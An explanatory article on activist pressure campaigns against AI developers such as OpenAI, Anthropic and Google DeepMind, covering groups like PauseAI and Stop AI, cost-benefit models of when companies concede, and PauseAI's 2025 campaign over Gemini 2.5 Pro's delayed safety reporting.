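# Pressure campaigns on AI companies: how demands and targets affect results

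## What a pressure campaign on an AI company is

A pressure campaign is an organised effort to make a company change its conduct by harming its interests or threatening to. Since 2023, activists, watchdog groups and customers have aimed such campaigns at the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of these campaigners believe that a company's models are dangerous but cannot yet say which safeguard would be enough. They have to decide whether to campaign now or wait until they know and, if they start now, what to ask for and which company to target.

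When The Midas Project, a nonprofit that presses AI companies on safety, announced its first major campaign, it conceded that "nobody knows exactly what guardrails will be most useful." Its model was the campaign for cage-free eggs, in which groups such as The Humane League threatened to expose food companies that fell short of their customers' expectations. Virtually all US food companies promised to go cage-free, though The Midas Project said it was an open question how many would keep the promise. AI campaigners have no demand as settled as getting hens out of battery cages, and they disagree about how much that matters.

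A campaign's demand is what it asks for (campaigners often say "ask"). The target is the institution that the campaign names and that could end it by meeting the demand. An intermediary is a group through which pressure reaches the target, such as customers, staff, investors or legislators. The concession cost is what the target would lose by meeting the demand, and the disruption cost is what the campaign takes from it in sales, staff, reputation or political standing if it refuses. *Corporate campaigns determining the scale of the ask*, a report from the animal movement, describes the simplest tactic as disrupting a business directly until refusing harms it more than giving in. *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* describes a softer approach, in which campaigners use public awareness and a company's reputation to change its incentives.

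### The campaigners

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023 as a network of local groups that protest legally and call for a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both taken part in PauseAI, launched Stop AI in 2024. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI smarter than humans, and uses civil disobedience such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. "I kicked them out," said Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI in the US, in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). They had quarrelled over breaking the law.

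The Midas Project, which describes itself as a watchdog, now also investigates companies as well as campaigning. In June 2025 it and another watchdog released a long report on OpenAI's conduct (Tech Oversight Project, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). Stop the AI Race, a separate group from Stop AI, organises marches past the developers' San Francisco offices. It is led by Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who once went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. About 400 people joined its march in July 2026 (Financial Express, *'Stop AI Race'*, 2026). QuitGPT, a boycott urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, began over a donation by OpenAI's president to a pro-Trump fund. It was gaining momentum in March 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon (Farrant, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, 2026).

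### Who the target is

Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, suggested identifying a campaign's target by asking which institution the campaign materials name, or which institution can end the campaign by adopting the demands. He was replying to a reader of his announcement who doubted that campaigns could move a company that sells only to other businesses. Johnston said that animal groups had had their greatest success with such companies, the foodservice providers that hold large contracts with hospitals and universities. The reader countered that the real target was then the hospital or university. Johnston disagreed, and by either of his tests the target is the foodservice provider. The hospital is an intermediary, and the pressure on the provider is the risk that the hospital will give its contract to a competitor.

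QuitGPT's target is clearly OpenAI, since the campaign's materials name the company and the company could end the boycott. In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers said they would stop once OpenAI's executives had committed to end all donations to Trump and to Big Tech's political funds, and the company had refused to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They also want verification. Subscribers who cancel are the intermediaries. The University of Edinburgh is also an intermediary, in a sense, because a supporter there gathered 500 signatures urging it to drop a contract worth over a million dollars a year. Considered alone, the petition targets the university, since it names the university and only the university can grant it. Within the larger boycott, the university has the same role as the hospital in Johnston's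 example.

A march through San Francisco in September 2026 is much harder to sort, because no single institution could have met all its demands. According to Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă”*, several dozen protesters walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to city hall. They wanted a pause, which the companies could begin, in developing ever more powerful systems. They asked employees of both companies to leave their jobs and press for internationally agreed limits. They also urged the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local state of emergency over AI, and they wanted a global treaty, which only national governments can make. It makes sense to apply Johnston's tests to each demand separately. The companies are the target of the demand for a pause, their employees are intermediaries, and the other demands are addressed to governments.

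A demand that only a government can meet is lobbying, even when people make it outside a company's office. In November 2026, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to call for a US-China treaty against superintelligence, which OpenAI has no power to sign, days before the two countries' presidents were to meet, according to Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*. A rally there a month earlier combined lobbying with pressure on the company by calling for a freeze on rapid AI development and for Congress to write better rules, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Stop AI addresses its written demand for a permanent ban to governments but has blocked OpenAI's doors, so OpenAI faces disruption that no concession of its own could end. ControlAI, which Transformer counts among the same family of groups, organises no demonstrations and has instead persuaded British MPs and Lords to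 sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

What counts as a pressure campaign on an AI company is open to dispute. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* covers a letter of July 2026 whose signatories included chief executives of AI companies. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." He was in effect applying Johnston's second test and concluding that the signatories had written to the wrong recipient. The letter already partly answers his objection by acknowledging that no company or country will slow down alone.

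Private advice differs from a campaign because the adviser threatens nothing. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes this as the traditional approach in AI safety, where people worked with labs and think tanks to influence safety procedures and policy. For instance, the research nonprofit METR offers in *Published company policies* to help developers write safety rules and supplies sample drafts, and a company that ignores the offer loses only that help.

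### Kinds of demand

A specific demand states who must do what, by when, and how anyone could check. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* describes one that the group made in June 2025 outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI called on the company to disclose, for each model release, which government agencies and outside parties were testing the model and on what timetable. The deadline is each model's release, and anyone can check compliance by reading what the company publishes.

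An open demand states a concern or a direction but not the act that would satisfy it. In February 2026 PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. PauseAI Global's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that people with worries about safety, labour, democracy and art had all reached one conclusion, "slow down", according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. An executive could not have worked out from this what to do, but the vagueness let people march together who would have split over a narrower demand. The march also included a more definite request, that the chief executives of the leading companies publicly support a pause, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

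A campaign makes a procedural demand when it asks a company to write, publish or follow a policy whose content the company largely decides. The Midas Project's first campaign, for example, called on Cognition, a startup that makes an autonomous coding agent, to release an "industry-standard evaluation-based safety policy". Anyone could check whether Cognition had published one. Such demands suit a group that does not know which safeguards work, but the company's control over the content also explains why some activists, as Johnston acknowledged, dismiss these policies as "safety washing".

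A single campaign can make both open-ended and specific demands. QuitGPT's organisers say their core goal is for OpenAI to "stop enabling authoritarianism", which is very open-ended, but they attach much more specific conditions on donations, surveillance and weapons.

A demand's precision is separate from its size, which here means how much the company would give up by agreeing to it. "Stop training new models today" is precise, and a developer that agreed would give up a great deal, perhaps its position in the industry. The request that Google DeepMind name its outside testers is about as precise, but the company would give up almost nothing by comparison. PauseAI made that request while stating on the same page that its ultimate goal is a moratorium on frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models. The size of an open-ended demand such as "slow down" is unclear, because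 it might mean delaying one product by a month or ending a company's lead.

In March 2026 Stop The AI Race (2026) asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other lab did the same. By July the group had specified that the other labs would have to pause "credibly". It is clear what the group wants each chief executive to do, and easy to check whether they have done it, because the commitment has to be public. The purpose of the pause is less clear. SFist complained in *A 'Stop the AI Race' Rally and Protest Planned Saturday* (2026) that the organisers were not explicit about what they wanted to accomplish during a pause, and thought it impossible that every Chinese company would agree to one.

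The size of the demand depends on whether one counts the public promise or the pause itself. A chief executive can make the promise easily, but pausing would be an enormous sacrifice for the company. Because the company would have to pause only if all its rivals did too, an executive who shares SFist's doubts could make the promise and expect never to have to keep it. Some supporters see this condition as a strength. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Sloan (2026) said that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, but came to this one because someone "could conceivably" meet its objective.

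### The promises that campaigners invoke

Campaigners who cannot say which safeguard is right can still point to what the companies have promised. Many of those promises are in frontier safety policies, which are developers' published rules for testing their most capable models and acting on the results. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. In most of these policies, the developer names a capability that would pose a severe risk, such as real help with making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model comes close to that capability, the developer promises to guard the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy) more tightly and to restrict what users can do with it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies in December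 2025. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development.

A company can mostly rewrite its own policy when it likes. METR's index lists nine versions of Anthropic's since 2023, and Stop the AI Race told its marchers that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. But California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind, so demanding that such a company merely have one adds little to what the law already requires. The developer still decides much of what goes into it.

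The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are promises that companies made jointly. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

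These commitments are voluntary and loosely worded. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and must explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk, "if at all". They may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. PauseAI based its Google DeepMind protest on the claim that Google had broken these commitments. The duty to publish a framework is easier to check than the clauses on outside testing. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published none by December 2025, while IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents.

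### Three positions on demands

Some campaigners and critics think a group should settle on a specific demand before it applies any pressure. A company can answer a vague demand with a vague promise, and the public may then believe the company has solved the problem. *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* warns that campaigners can easily push companies to "do more to look better, rather than doing more to be better". On this view, a group without a specific demand should work one out first or demand something the company has already promised.

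Others would start campaigning now and settle the details along the way. The Midas Project leans this way in its announcement, saying that regulation is not coming quickly enough, the science is unsettled, and companies meanwhile choose their own safeguards with little outside incentive to make them demanding. A company also knows its own systems better than any outsider, so pressure might move it to look for safeguards that campaigners could not have specified. This depends on the company using its freedom to find good safeguards rather than cheap ones.

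PauseAI and Stop the AI Race take a third position and demand a pause. Their demand can be precise while the science is unsettled, because they can ask a company to stop until somebody knows which safeguard would be enough. But a pause is a large concession, and a company that would publish a report to end a protest may put up with years of protest before it stops training models.

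## Why companies give in to campaigns

A company has a financial reason to concede when conceding would cost it less than refusing. If C is the concession cost and D is the disruption cost, the company should concede when

C < qD + R

Here q is the chance that the campaign will inflict the disruption, and R is whatever the company gains by conceding, such as public praise or a promise that the campaigners will leave it alone. In a hypothetical case, meeting a demand would cost a supermarket $3 million, and the disruption would cost it $20 million. If its managers put the chance of disruption at one in ten, they expect refusing to cost $2 million, so they refuse. At one in five, they expect refusing to cost $4 million, so they concede. They would also concede at one in ten if they valued the campaigners' praise at $1.5 million. Campaigners can therefore improve their chances by asking for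 less, threatening greater losses, making the threat more believable or offering a better reward.

### Where the model comes from

The two costs come from research on the American civil rights movement. Joseph Luders of Yeshiva University studied how businesses responded to the movement in a 2006 article, and then wrote a book on it. In the book's last chapter, *Conclusion*, he argues that the movement's results depended on the costs it imposed on its targets. He also considered third parties, such as the press and opposing movements, because they affect the costs a target expects. A Southern shopkeeper could lose trade to a sit-in at his lunch counter, but he could also lose white customers if he desegregated it.

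Separating the cost of enduring a protest from the cost of meeting its demand helps to explain why equally fierce protests get different responses. A business that protest hurts badly will probably settle if it can meet the demand cheaply. One that protest barely hurts will hold out against an expensive demand. If both costs are high, the business may waver.

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, turned the comparison into a formal model. They treat a campaign as a take-it-or-leave-it offer with three parts: a demand, a reward for meeting it and a harm for rejecting it. The company concedes only if

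π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x_0) − h

where π(x_0) is its profit under its current practices, π(x_D) is its profit after meeting the demand, r is the reward and h is the harm. Moving the profits to one side gives π(x_0) − π(x_D) ≤ h + r, so the concession cost can be no greater than the harm and the reward together. This is the inequality above with q set to 1. In a footnote, Baron and Diermeier allow for campaigners who may fail to raise the money they need, and there the same probability multiplies both the harm and the reward. It makes sense to discount R in this way when the reward is a promise to stop campaigning, since the company cannot be sure that the campaigners will keep it.

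The model also implies that campaigners with a stronger threat can demand more. They want as much change as they can get, so they raise the demand until the company only just prefers to concede. In the paper's worked example, each unit of change costs the company a fixed amount, η, and the largest demand that can succeed is (h + r)/η units, where h is the harm and r is the reward. Campaigners who double both can ask for twice as much. The company ends up worse off than if nobody had campaigned, whether it concedes or refuses, and Baron and Diermeier compare the arrangement to extortion.

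Some companies refuse on principle, whatever the consequences. Baron and Diermeier call these companies recalcitrant and the others responsive, and campaigners have to guess which kind they face. It makes sense for campaigners to demand more of a company that is more likely to be responsive, so a company can gain by looking stubborn, for instance by fighting lawsuits it could have settled. A company that gives in also shows the next group of campaigners that pressure works on it, and its managers should count that risk as part of C.

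A company can also fight back, by putting its case to the public or reassuring its customers. Baron and Diermeier write the campaign's chance of success as

q = θh / (θh + f)

where θ is the public's sympathy for the campaign and f is how hard the company fights. The chance is one half when θh equals f. Fighting costs money, and the company suffers the harm for as long as the fight lasts, even if it wins. Suppose that the threatened harm is $100 million, the company has an even chance of winning, the fight takes up a fifth of the campaign's planned length, and fighting costs $10 million. On average, refusing then costs $70 million: $50 million for the chance of losing, $10 million for the harm suffered during fights that the company goes on to win, and $10 million for the fight itself. The simple inequality, which counts only qD, would put the cost of refusing at $50 million. But a demand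 that would cost the company $90 million, and would succeed if the harm were certain, now gets a fight.

Campaigners can avoid a fight if the company believes they will not exploit a victory. In the model, a company fights from the start if it expects the campaigners to win and then demand everything they can get. If the campaigners can commit to a smaller demand, a responsive company gives in at once.

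Most of the paper's cases come from the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an environmental group that expected each campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year. The home improvement chain Lowe's agreed to stop selling wood from old-growth forests before RAN had run any advertisements against it. Its larger competitor Home Depot had already given in, so Lowe's had good reason to take the threat seriously. RAN also pressed banks over their lending to environmentally damaging projects. Citigroup conceded after three years, JP Morgan Chase after one, and Bank of America immediately. The inequality is consistent with all three responses only if the banks put different values on the costs or on q, and nobody measured those values.

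Competitors also affect the concession cost. A company that accepts higher costs alone loses ground to competitors that don't, but it can expect to lose less if it thinks the campaigners will target those competitors next. After Citigroup conceded to the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), its chief executive offered to call RAN's next two targets and urge them to make similar changes, and RAN accepted.

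The threat of a campaign can also lead companies to change before campaigners target them. In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, a company can prevent a campaign by making less than half the change that campaigners would have demanded, if it can trust them not to target it anyway. Campaigners accept the smaller change because it spares them the cost of a campaign and the risk of losing it.

### What campaigns cost companies

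Much of the evidence on disruption costs comes from share prices. The animal movement's report on how much to ask for brings together studies of how companies' share prices changed after news of poor labour practices, pollution, harassment or discrimination. The statistically significant short-term falls ranged from 0.82% to 5.67%, and the report uses 1 to 5% as a rule of thumb.

The 0.82% figure comes from Michael Rock's 2003 study of American clothing and shoe companies exposed for using sweatshops. The companies lost an average of $69.9 million in share value, from $3.25 million at K-Mart to $166.6 million at Target. When Reebok agreed to phase out sweatshop labour, its share value rose by 1.65%, or $19.35 million. That rise is a rough measure of R, but it covers only one company on one occasion.

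The figure of 5.67% comes from Spuma Rao's study of published reports of pollution, which differ from campaigns. A company that has polluted a river may face fines and a clean-up bill even if nobody campaigns against it, but D should include only the losses that the company could avoid by conceding. A fall in the share price may also include some of C, because investors who expect the company to give in will pay less for its shares to allow for the cost of doing so.

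Other studies, including one by Tim Bartley and Curtis Child, found no significant effect, and the results depended on which events the researchers counted and over what period. According to the animal movement's report, researchers tend to study the most notable campaigns, so their figures describe successful campaigns better than average ones. Most of the studies follow share prices for only a few days, but a Pentland Analytics review of 125 of the largest corporate crises between 2008 and 2018 found an average loss of 5% of expected market value over the following year. The companies soon split into a group that gained value and a group that lost much more than the average, so the 5% is a poor guide to what any one of them should have expected.

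King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, studied 133 boycotts of publicly traded companies in the US between 1990 and 2005. The boycotts had 189 targets, of which he could analyse 177. He used how each company's shares had moved with the market over the previous 239 days to predict how they would move on the day the boycott was announced and the day after. He treated the difference between the predicted and actual movement as the boycott's effect. He left out cases where other major news, such as an earnings announcement, fell on the same days.

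According to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a summary of the study, shares fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced and by 0.7% for each day of national press coverage. The 0.5% fall is below the animal movement's range of 1 to 5%. A boycott that stayed in the news for several days could reach that range if the daily falls added up and the price did not recover, but two-day measurements cannot show whether it recovered later.

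The initial fall in share price depended more on the company than on the campaigners. Large companies were more vulnerable, while companies with spare resources were better protected. Campaigners had more influence over press coverage, which increased with formal organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements. None of these affected the initial fall in share price.

According to King, several studies, including his own from 2008, found that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. In the 2008 study, boycotts were most likely to succeed when they received a lot of media attention, and the attention had a stronger effect on companies whose reputations had recently declined. RAN's victories over the banks fit this pattern. A *Wall Street Journal* columnist quoted by Baron and Diermeier attributed those victories to three years of financial scandals that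 had left the banks without the credibility to stand up to the group.

The one-quarter figure probably overstates how often boycotts succeed, because King's 2011 sample included only boycotts that appeared in at least one of five national newspapers, and most failed boycotts probably never do. "Some concession" also covers a wide range of outcomes. When Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota in 2001 over an advertisement that he said reinforced racial stereotypes, the company withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35% increase in its budget for spending with minority businesses. Burger King, which a Christian group boycotted in 1990 for sponsoring television shows it considered indecent, responded with a costly newspaper campaign defending its image and its support for "traditional American values on television".

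King doubted that most of this pressure came through lost sales, and concluded that boycotts bring about change by threatening a company's reputation. RAN avoids the word "boycott" because it finds it too hard to prove to a company that a campaign has reduced its sales. But some campaigns do seem to have reduced sales. Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, reports that sales fell by 4.7% after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and that Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott over the closure of a factory in Honduras. Soule argues the "yes" side of the title's question in her slides, so these are presumably among the stronger cases.

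A company's best response may also change as campaigns become more common. In 2011 King advised highly admired companies to concede early, before coverage overwhelmed them. He has also told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that, with so many companies under attack, a target might do better to "wait it out", because a boycott could be in the news one day and gone the next. Every additional campaign competes with the others for public attention and lowers their q in the inequality.

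### The cage-free comparison

The animal movement's report uses its range of 1 to 5% to explain why so many American food companies promised to go cage-free. It values the US food and grocery retail industry at $750 billion, so it estimates that successful campaigns could do $7.5 billion to $37.5 billion of damage. Converting the country's egg farms from cages to cage-free systems would cost about $6 billion. On these figures, giving in made financial sense, since even the lowest estimate of the damage exceeds the cost of converting.

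The $750 billion is probably the wrong base. The report calls it an "evaluation" of the industry, but it comes from Grand View Research, which publishes estimates of market size, normally meaning a year's sales. The share-price studies measured falls in the value of companies' shares, and a grocer with thin profit margins can be worth much less than its annual sales. If grocers' shares were worth a third of their annual sales (an invented ratio), the base would be $250 billion and the damage between $2.5 billion and $12.5 billion. The $6 billion would then fall within the range, and campaigners would need to reduce the value of the whole industry by at least 2.4%.

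The estimated damage depends on the percentage fall as much as on the base. Applying only the falls found in the two studies of campaigns and exposés (0.5% in King's and 0.82% in Rock's) to the full $750 billion gives damage of between $3.75 billion and $6.15 billion, which is roughly the cost of conversion or less.

Campaigners could not do this damage to every company at once. King measured how far a company's shares fell compared with the market, so those falls cannot simply be added up across an industry. Boycotting a whole industry is also harder than boycotting one company. Baron and Diermeier point out that drivers can easily avoid one oil company but not all of them. Campaigners also have limited money, and RAN planned to run no more than three campaigns at a time.

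The costs in the comparison also fall on different businesses. Egg producers have to pay for new barns, while supermarkets and restaurant chains face damage to their reputations. A supermarket's concession cost is the higher price it pays for eggs, minus whatever it can pass on to shoppers, and the $6 billion does not measure that. The comparison leaves out q, in effect assuming that every campaign succeeds.

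The better test is whether each company, when campaigners targeted it, expected to lose more by refusing than by paying extra for eggs. This seems plausible for many companies, since eggs are a small part of what a supermarket sells and the campaigns threatened its whole brand. Without assuming $37.5 billion of damage, it would explain why so many companies made promises, but confirming it would require a separate calculation for each company.

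### Two demands on an AI developer

An AI developer that has not sold shares to the public has no daily share price to fall, but campaigners can still make it lose subscriptions, business contracts, staff and political goodwill, or make investors less generous when it next raises money. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a private developer sells $20 billion of services a year and that its annual sales are growing by $20 billion each year. A successful campaign would cost it 1% of a year's sales, or $200 million, and its managers put the chance of success at one in ten. They think praise for conceding would be worth $5 million.

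| | Publish a test report | Halt a training run for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Concession cost (C) | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Expected disruption (qD) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Gain from conceding (R) | $5 million | $5 million |
| Decision | Concede | Refuse |

The report would mostly take staff time, while the halt would be expensive because the company is growing. If the halt left the company three months behind its planned sales for a year, it would sell about $5 billion less over that year. Even a campaign that was certain to succeed would have to cost the company about a quarter of a year's sales before conceding made financial sense. The same halt might cost a company with flat sales very little.

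Publishing the report is cheap only if the tests go well. If they revealed a flaw that kept the company a month behind its planned sales for a year, the cost of conceding would rise to about $1.7 billion, and the managers would have a strong reason to refuse. They might also run easier tests.

Suppose investors value this company at $300 billion. If the share-price percentages apply, a fall of 1 to 5% would be a loss of $3 billion to $15 billion, and the top of that range is three times the cost of the halt. Multiplied by the one-in-ten chance of success, the loss is $300 million to $1.5 billion, so the managers still refuse, but by a much smaller margin. The result therefore depends heavily on whether figures from shoe companies and supermarkets apply to AI companies, which there is reason to doubt. Investors value a young company this highly because of what they expect it to build. A boycott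 may do little to change that expectation, but halting a training run threatens it directly, so a valuation that makes D look large also makes C larger.

Much of what the company loses by halting comes from rivals gaining an advantage. If those rivals halted at the same time, C would fall, perhaps by a lot.

### Where the model fails

The inequality assumes that managers care only about what a decision costs the company, but sometimes they already agree with their critics. When RAN approached Kinko's, the copying chain, managers concluded that RAN's demands matched the company's environmental policies and quickly pledged to stop buying products made from old-growth timber. Counting the managers' satisfaction as part of R would let the model explain any concession after the fact, so it would predict nothing.

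Pressure may even weaken managers' goodwill. The animal movement's report cites a survey of 111 Dutch companies in which social performance was more closely linked to managers' moral motives than to their commercial ones. It also cites research suggesting that outside incentives tend to crowd out moral motives. But managers may exaggerate their virtue in such surveys, and companies with poor records may not respond. The evidence is a reason to speak to sympathetic managers before threatening them, but it does not show that threats generally backfire.

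Managers can also misjudge a campaign, because they act on the damage they expect, which may be far from the damage it would do. In one survey in the animal movement's report, executives attributed an average of 63% of their companies' market value to reputation. The consultancy Reputation Dividend used a statistical model to estimate the share at about 26% for large American companies. The survey and the model defined reputation differently, and many of the executives included the quality of their products. Still, managers who believed the higher figure might concede to a campaign that could hardly have hurt their companies.

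A manager who watched only the share price in the first two days could also wrongly decide that a boycott had failed. Kellogg School reports that the shares of highly admired companies in King's study did not fall at first, but these companies went on to attract 4.4 times as much press coverage as companies outside *Fortune*'s ranking of admired firms.

Finally, the model assumes that the company knows how to do what the campaigners want. Hatcheries kill male chicks, which lay no eggs, and the animal movement's report argues that a campaign against this practice would have been futile while the technology to avoid it was still in development. If campaigners demand that an AI company prove its next model is safe, the company may be in the same position. Its managers cannot estimate C for something that nobody knows how to do, and even if they wanted to comply, they could only stop building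 the model or offer something easier than proof.

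## The case for fixing a specific demand first

Managers cannot compare the cost of conceding with the cost of refusing unless they know what campaigners want. For the imaginary developer with $20 billion of yearly sales, publishing a test report would cost $5 million and halting a training run would cost $5 billion. If campaigners tell it to "act responsibly", its managers cannot tell which of these would satisfy the campaigners. If campaigners ask for the report, any managers who favour conceding can show their colleagues what it would cost.

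A specific demand also lets supporters see whether the campaign has won. If the campaign asked for a report, customers who cancelled their subscriptions can check whether the company has published it before deciding whether to come back. But if the campaign asked for responsible conduct, the company can announce that it has always behaved responsibly, and some customers will believe it. The company then escapes part of the pressure without conceding anything.

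Managers will also want to know whether conceding would end the campaign. Suppose they expect refusing to cost $20 million, and they ignore any praise for conceding. Spending $5 million on the report makes financial sense only if there is at least a one in four chance that the campaigners will then leave the company alone. Campaigners can make that chance high by putting their demand in writing, because everyone would see them break their word if they carried on, and the next company would have less reason to deal with them. If they ask only for responsible conduct, they can always ask for something more. Managers who put the chance at one in ten would expect the $5 million report to save them only $2 million, so they would refuse.

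Finally, campaigners can hold every company in an industry to the same specific demand, which makes it easier for each one to concede. Once one company has met the demand, its competitors also find it harder to claim that meeting it is impossible.

The promise to stop is probably the weakest part of this case, because a group can speak only for itself. If PauseAI called off a protest at OpenAI, Stop AI could still block the doors. A group that openly wants much more than it is asking for will also struggle to convince a company that one concession will satisfy it.

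### Turning a slogan into a demand

A specific demand needs an actor, an act, a deadline, a threshold (how much is enough, and in which cases) and evidence that outsiders can inspect. "Take safety seriously" has none of these. Campaigners could turn it into a demand on Google DeepMind in four steps:

1. *Google DeepMind should let outside experts test its models for dangerous capabilities.* This names an actor and an act, but the company could comply by letting one professor test one model a year after its release.
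2. *Google DeepMind should let outside experts test its models for dangerous capabilities before it releases them.* This adds a deadline, but the company could give the experts a single afternoon, or say that an early version does not count as a release.
3. *Before the public can use any new Google DeepMind model, at least two outside organisations should have four weeks to test whether it helps people to make biological weapons or break into computers.* This adds thresholds for the number of testers, the time they get and the models they test, but the public still could not tell whether the tests had happened.
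4. *On the day of release, Google DeepMind should also publish the organisations' names, the dates of their tests and their own summaries of the results.* Anyone can now check compliance by reading what the company publishes and asking the organisations whether it is accurate.

The thresholds are the hardest part to defend. Nobody has shown that four weeks is long enough or that two organisations are enough, so campaigners who want numbers have to choose them with little evidence. The thresholds can also greatly change how much a demand costs. Publishing the testers' names would cost the imaginary developer almost nothing, but tests that left it four weeks behind its planned sales for a year would cost it about $1.5 billion. Campaigners who write out the whole demand can see this in advance and decide whether the four weeks are worth fighting for.

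### One change or several

The farm animal movement has campaigned for both simple and complicated demands. Its cage-free campaigns ask food companies only to stop using eggs from caged hens. The Better Chicken Commitment, which concerns meat chickens, combines several changes, including more space, slower-growing breeds and less painful slaughter. According to the animal movement's report on how much to ask for, each added element can do more for the animals, but it also costs the company more and makes the demand harder to explain to the public and the company's decision makers. The cage-free demand leaves a lot out, since a cage-free hen may still live in a crowded barn.

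Suppose a supermarket expects to lose $10 million if it refuses a campaign's demand. Better litter and lighting for its suppliers' chickens would cost it $2 million, more space would cost $5 million and slower-growing breeds would cost $12 million. Campaigners can win the first two changes, which would cost $7 million together. If they insist on all three, which would cost $19 million, they may win nothing, even if changing the breed would help the birds most. The report suggests prioritizing the changes that improve welfare most for each dollar the company spends, and stopping when the total cost reaches the damage the campaign could do.

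A complicated demand may also attract less public support. The report cites research by Charles Eesley and Michael Lenox, which found that companies were more likely to respond well to requests on well-defined issues that the public accepted. It infers that simple demands are easier to win, except perhaps in certification schemes such as fair trade, where shoppers can support a long list of standards by recognising one label. None of this measures how much each extra element hurts a campaign. Comparing the two chicken campaigns wouldn't either, because they ask different industries to bear different costs.

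AI campaigners can use the promises that companies have already signed much as they would use a fair trade label. PauseAI's message outside Google DeepMind was "Stick to your commitments." The slogan is short enough for a placard and refers to a detailed agreement with eight numbered paragraphs.

### The Google DeepMind campaign

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that there was no model card (a document describing a model and its tests) because the release was "experimental". She said Google releases such models in a limited way to collect feedback, and publishes the card when it launches the finished product. But TIME pointed out that Google had already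 offered this model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release. The company did not answer when the magazine asked whether it had submitted the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, or to the institute's American counterpart. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

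On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a model card that did not mention outside testing. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". Google said that any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). An expanded card on 28 April mentioned "third party external testers" but did not name them.

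The 9 May version, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), said that outsiders had tested the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it gave only Google's own results. It also disclosed that the March model had reached Google's early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. Google sets that level well below the one at which it thinks a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm, and the model had not reached the higher level. People outside the company had been waiting to see findings like the early warning.

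A longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in June. It describes an exercise in which specialists in fields such as biology and logistics played attackers and tried to plan a mission with the model's help. The model gave them detailed and often accurate information, but the steps it suggested were too general to help a real attacker. The report identifies those who ran the exercise only as "an external group".

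PauseAI accused Google of breaking two of the Seoul commitments. Paragraph I covers assessing a model's risks before deploying it, and PauseAI said Google violated its spirit by publishing its first safety report late and leaving out any outside tests. Paragraph VIII covers explaining how, "if at all", outsiders take part. PauseAI said Google explicitly violated this one by not stating whether governments had tested the model, even after reporters asked.

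On 30 June, PauseAI supporters staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London offices. The group had announced in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that more than 100 people would attend, and it later called the protest its biggest yet. Its requests were narrow, but Loubser's local newspaper article, *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, mentions the broken promises without listing the requests. The article mostly covers the demonstrators' fears of extinction and job losses and their calls for regulation. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the newspaper that the company was adapting its testing and reporting as the technology changed, which did not answer any of the requests.

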